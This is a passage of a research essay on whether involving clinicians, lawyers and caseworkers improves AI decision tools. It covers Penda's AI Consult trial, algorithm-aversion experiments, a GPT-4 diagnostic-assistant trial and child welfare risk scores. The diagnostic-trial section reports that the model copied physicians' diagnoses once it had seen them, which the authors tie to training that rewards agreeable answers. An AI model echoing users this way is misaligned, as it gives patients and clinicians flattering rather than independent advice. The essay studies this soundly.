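A large change in treatment errors can produce a very small change in treatment failures. In the earlier study, raters found treatment errors in more than half of all visits without AI, but only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. Most of the errors that raters find therefore do not lead to a failure in that time. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all failures, and AI Consult prevents 13% of those errors. Failures would then fall from 20 to about 18.7 per 1,000 patients.

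The trial could not have detected such a difference. With about 4,650 patients in each group, that difference would mean roughly 93 failures in one group and 87 in the other, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 14. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very ambitious for a tool whose advice clinicians could ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

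Many primary care patients also get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri described a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose whose fast heart rate triggered a yellow signal. She listened to the baby's heart, heard an unusual sound and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed the defect, the cold might still have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial would probably have counted the visit as a success.

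Patients' behaviour can make better care harder to detect. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some in the first group may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted. A tool that discourages unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek a second opinion.

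The trial may also have tested a weaker form of the intervention. Its researchers added no incentives to use AI Consult, whereas the best results in the earlier study came after Penda started coaching and ranking its clinicians. The comparison group also had some indirect exposure to the tool, since clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other. If the new random assignment placed some of the earlier AI users in the comparison group, they may have kept good habits from using the tool, which would make it look less effective.

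### The missing comparison

Both studies took place in a private urban network with electronic records, its own laboratories and regular quality checks. A public clinic with more room for improvement might benefit more, but only if it has the computers, internet and staff to run the tool. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might give better advice.

Neither study can show how much the clinicians' feedback improved AI Consult, because both compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, and neither tested a version designed without clinicians. The pop-up loop and the alerts about children's blood pressure were worth fixing, but an experienced software team might have found some of these problems on its own. Comparing the first version with the second can't isolate the effect of the feedback either, because the second also ran automatically and, from March 2025,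 came with about seven weeks of coaching.

Penda could test this fairly cheaply, since most of the clinicians' contribution is in the prompt. It could randomly assign clinicians either the prompt from before the first month of feedback or the revised one, keeping the model, speed and coaching the same. If the revised prompt led clinicians to act on more of the valid alerts and make fewer errors, Penda would know that clinicians' feedback had improved the tool.

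## Does involving practitioners improve the result?

Penda's two studies of AI Consult could not show whether the clinicians' suggestions had improved it. That would require comparing it with a version built without practitioners. Involving practitioners might make a tool more accurate, lead more people to use it, or leave clients and patients better off, and it could easily do one of these without the others.

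### An experiment that would answer the question

A fair test might start with ten software teams that have the same model, budget and deadline. Researchers would choose five at random to work with public defenders throughout. The other five would spend the same number of hours on ordinary design work, such as reading earlier research and testing their software themselves. The researchers would then randomly assign each defender office one of the ten tools or no tool, and compare errors, use and case outcomes.

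If only one team works with defenders and one works without them, the better tool might come from better programmers, however many defenders try it. The teams need equal hours because any extra design work might help. It would also help to tell only some offices who worked on their tool, because defenders may be more willing to use software their colleagues helped build, even if it is no better.

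Nobody seems to have run an experiment to test whether involving lawyers or clinicians in the design of an AI tool improves it. In their 2025 proposal for a workshop on public-sector AI, Saxena and colleagues write that there is "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI. They say projects have traditionally measured simple outcomes, such as the number and diversity of participants and public trust in the technology. A project could do well on all of these and still produce a tool that makes more mistakes than the one it replaces.

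### What older software projects found

Researchers have studied user participation in developing ordinary business software for decades. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008) combined the results of 82 studies and found that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with stronger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. Compared with research on participation in management more broadly, the effects on attitudes were similar, but the effect on productivity was smaller in software projects.

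The effect on attitudes may largely reflect how strongly academics and consultants had promoted participation, according to He and King. They advise developers who want people to accept a system to make future users feel involved, and those who want higher productivity to use the sessions to learn what they don't know about the work. For example, letting radiologists choose between two layouts might make them more willing to accept a tool, but asking them when they leave an enlarged heart out of a report is more likely to raise productivity.

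Reviews from this period disagree about how much participation matters. Harris and Weistroffer (2008), in *Does User Participation Lead to System Success?*, reviewed 14 newer studies and concluded that participation is critical. Bachore and Zhou (2009), in *A Critical Review of the Role of User Participation in IS Success*, started from the view that the exact relationship between participation and success was unclear, and tried to explain why 46 studies had produced mixed results.

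Even if the reviews agreed, they would not settle whether involving users improves the result, because much of this research consists of surveys of finished projects. A well-run organization may both consult its users and produce good software. People who like a system may also remember having had more say in it than they did.

### Does some control make people use an algorithm?

Experiments can separate cause from effect more clearly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict real high school students' rankings on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could base their 20 predictions on a statistical model, but the researchers told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

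The researchers randomly varied how much people could change the model's predictions if they chose to use it. They ran this experiment with 288 people in a university laboratory and 816 people online. (The laboratory study also had a group that saw every prediction and could use it freely. The table leaves it out because its members did not have to choose.)

| Experiment | Changes allowed | Chose the model (%) | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
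|---|---|---:|---:|
| Laboratory | None | 32 | – |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73 | 5.3 |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76 | 4.7 |
| Online | None | 47 | – |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71 | 5.0 |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71 | 2.6 |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68 | 1.3 |

People who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions, because more of them used it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse, but allowing adjustments can still lower the average error if more people then use the model. Suppose people miss by 25 percentiles on their own, by 17.5 with the untouched model and by 19 after adjusting it. If 32% use the untouched model, the average error is 0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 25 = 22.6. If 76% use the adjustable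 one, it falls to 0.76 × 19 + 0.24 × 25 = 20.4.

In another experiment, with 818 people, those who could change an algorithm's predictions were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again. This is encouraging because people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and the participants made their choice after seeing how well they had done.

In the online results, almost as many people used the predictions when they were allowed to change them by two percentiles as when they were allowed to change them by ten. A vendor might therefore win practitioners over with a trivial choice, so high use is poor evidence that practitioners had much influence on a tool.

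The experiments tested control over individual predictions, and none of the participants helped design the model. They were laboratory volunteers and online workers playing for small bonuses. A radiologist responsible for a patient might want far more control and have better reasons to overrule the software.

### A diagnostic assistant designed around physicians' work

In a 2024 trial, access to an unmodified language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model did much better by itself. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They wrote a long prompt for GPT-4, without fine-tuning it. The physician and the model each analyse the case, then the model shows where they agree and disagree and criticizes each diagnosis.

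Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two procedures. In one, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first wrote answers using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then could revise them after seeing the model's analysis. Their original answers were the baseline without AI. Physicians scored all the answers without knowing which involved AI.

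| Condition | Average score (%) | Gain over no AI, with 95% confidence interval (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician without AI | 75 | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82 | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then physician | 85 | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87 | – |

The order made no clear difference to the overall score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better (1.1 to 16). This is a reason to test the order again, but the interval is wide.

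Physicians who see the model's answer first may stick too closely to it, but if the physician answers first, the model may copy the physician. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for this copying. When the model had already seen the physician's three diagnoses, all three appeared in its own list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answer did not always help. Developers could avoid both problems by having the model analyse the case in a separate conversation and showing its answer only after the physician has committed to one.

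The gain in the physician-first group may slightly overstate the AI's benefit, because these physicians also had a second chance to think about each case. A control group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much the second chance helped. With the model's advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

Together, the two trials come fairly close to the ideal experiment. They used the same cases and scoring system, and physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did the model alone. Only the customized version significantly helped physicians, and Everett and colleagues credit the customization. But the trials involved different people at different times. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so greater experience may explain some of the improvement.

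The new trial also tested a design, not whether involving practitioners improved it. The research team included physicians, but the team based the system on earlier trials and research in psychology, and describes no co-design sessions with future users. The results suggest that fitting a tool to the way physicians think helps. It is still unclear whether developers need practitioners' help to do that.

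### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff called screeners decide whether to investigate a family after someone reports possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove a child from home.

The county consulted people about the project, but the process left little evidence that they influenced it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines the official documents. The county held six meetings about the project, and its list of outside stakeholders included caseworkers, supervisors, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the documents list affected families as participants. The county's public summary gives the number of meetings but not what people said at them.

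This was typical of the field. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found only one study of child welfare algorithms in which researchers had asked workers about their concerns and needs. It also describes workers' frustration at being pressured to use algorithms to standardize their decisions. A survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that 26 states had considered predictive software for child welfare by 2021.

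Screeners in Allegheny had to judge a family's situation as a whole, while the tool's score estimated the chance of a removal months or years later. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues compare scoring the screeners on the tool's target to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing" (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, 2022).

After the researchers published an analysis of the screeners' decisions, the county sent them corrected data, so they repeated the analysis. The table shows the share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where screeners had a choice.

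| Who decided | Black children (%) | White children (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

Screeners prevented a much wider gap by overriding the tool. But the gap was almost the same as before they had the tool, so the figures are not evidence that screeners were fairer with it than without it.

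The size of the hypothetical gap depends on how the tool is assumed to make decisions alone. The researchers assumed that every child it rated as high risk would be investigated, which would have meant more investigations of both groups. A higher cut-off could have produced a different gap. They also used recalculated scores because a fault had affected the original ones, so some apparent overrides may be cases where screeners saw a different score.

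The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the new analysis, the screeners were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think their data cannot show which is more accurate. Investigating a family can itself lead to a child's removal, so the decision to investigate influences the outcome that researchers use to judge it.

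Later research suggests that workers treat such scores as one piece of information among many. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but they did not object to algorithms on principle.

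A similar tool helped children in Colorado even though workers did not simply follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which families' risk scores workers could see, in a sample of 4,681 children. Workers consulted the scores in at least 73% of the decisions where they were available. Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, while the overall rate of investigations stayed the same. A combined index of possible harm also fell, but the drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Workers with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, although Black children made up less than 4% of the sample.

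Grimon and Mills think the tool worked partly because its designers responded to needs that workers expressed and local partners agreed to the choice of data. But all the workers used the same version, so the trial measures the benefit of having the tool, not of consulting workers about it. The evidence for Allegheny itself is weaker. A county-commissioned evaluation found smaller racial disparities after the tool's introduction, but less clear effects on children's welfare.

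### Can participation be more than public relations?

Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation can make a decision look legitimate even when the people consulted had no power to change it, citing Allegheny and Detroit as examples. They say agencies record the input they can count, such as meetings held and comments received, and that these records have no place for a demand not to use the system at all. Detroit police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents later argued against it at council hearings, but the council voted in 2020 to keep it.

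This is a serious charge, but it rests on 22 documents that the researchers selected. Documents can show what an agency left out of its account, but not everything that changed officials' minds. The theory is also hard to disprove, because Pandey and Saxena treat even a partial success in Oakland, California, as support for it.

Oakland is nevertheless the best answer to the charge. Its city council can approve police surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The law gives participants some power that the police cannot take away, but it has not been enough by itself. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents its members had requested.

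Agencies can also publish what they changed in response to feedback, as Saxena and colleagues say Boston did with its city technology plans. New Jersey's defender office similarly acted on feedback when it rejected NotebookLM after its lawyers tried it. An outsider can check that decision but would learn very little from a count of meetings.

It also matters when participation begins. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that it typically begins after someone else has set the objectives, and that people rarely have a right to challenge or audit the system once it is in use. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, found that participation often began earlier in a collection of 131 projects. Participants helped define the problem in 85 of them, but helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in nine. The collection includes only projects with documented influence, so it shows that early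 participation is possible but not how common it is.

### Who does the work, and whose interests count?

Another objection is that participation is unpaid labour. Mushkani describes a common criticism that communities supply data or legitimacy and get little in return. One answer is to pay participants, and the diagnostic trial offered trainee doctors $100 and senior doctors $199 for an hour. Where rules forbid payment, as in many public defender offices, employers could count the sessions as working time and reduce caseloads to match.

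Payment does not give people a say in a project, so Wang and colleagues tried to give restorative justice practitioners one by letting them influence the research agenda and asking them to check the findings. That is more respectful than collecting interviews and leaving, but the practitioners will benefit only if the planned tool is useful.

People who volunteer for AI projects may also differ from their colleagues. In the diagnostic trial, 91% of physicians were open to using AI for complex reasoning before they had tried the tool. Afterwards, at least 95% in each group said they would use it in their daily work. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this enthusiasm may reflect who signed up. The Princeton team had difficulty recruiting busy defenders, so those who took part may also have been atypical.

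This problem is easier to solve when testing a tool than when designing one. In Colorado, about 170 workers took part in the trial as part of their ordinary duties, so the results did not depend on a few enthusiasts. For design work, a manager could invite randomly chosen staff and give them time to attend. Some would still refuse, but their reasons would be worth recording.

Practitioners' interests can also differ from those of the people they serve. Allegheny's screeners could say whether a score helped them decide, but they could not speak for parents whose poverty might raise that score. Consulting families separately would bring up questions that professionals may never ask, including whether the county should use such data at all. Families would not necessarily reject the tool. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research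 in which both families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

Practitioners may still protect clients' interests, as screeners did when they overrode high scores. But a family can't know whether the screener on duty will do so. A right to see and contest the score would give families protection that doesn't depend on one worker's judgment.

The last objection is that feedback can preserve existing errors. A model trained to give answers physicians like may learn to agree with them, and Everett and colleagues link the copying in their trial to this kind of training. Child welfare tools have a related problem. They are trained on past decisions to remove children, so they can repeat any bias in those decisions, and workers who share the bias may not notice it in the scores.

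Developers can reduce this risk by testing a tool against evidence that the practitioners did not produce. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. These records miss neglected children who never reach a hospital, but they do not depend on a caseworker's opinion. For X-ray reports, a later scan or operation could show whether the radiologist and the model had both missed something.
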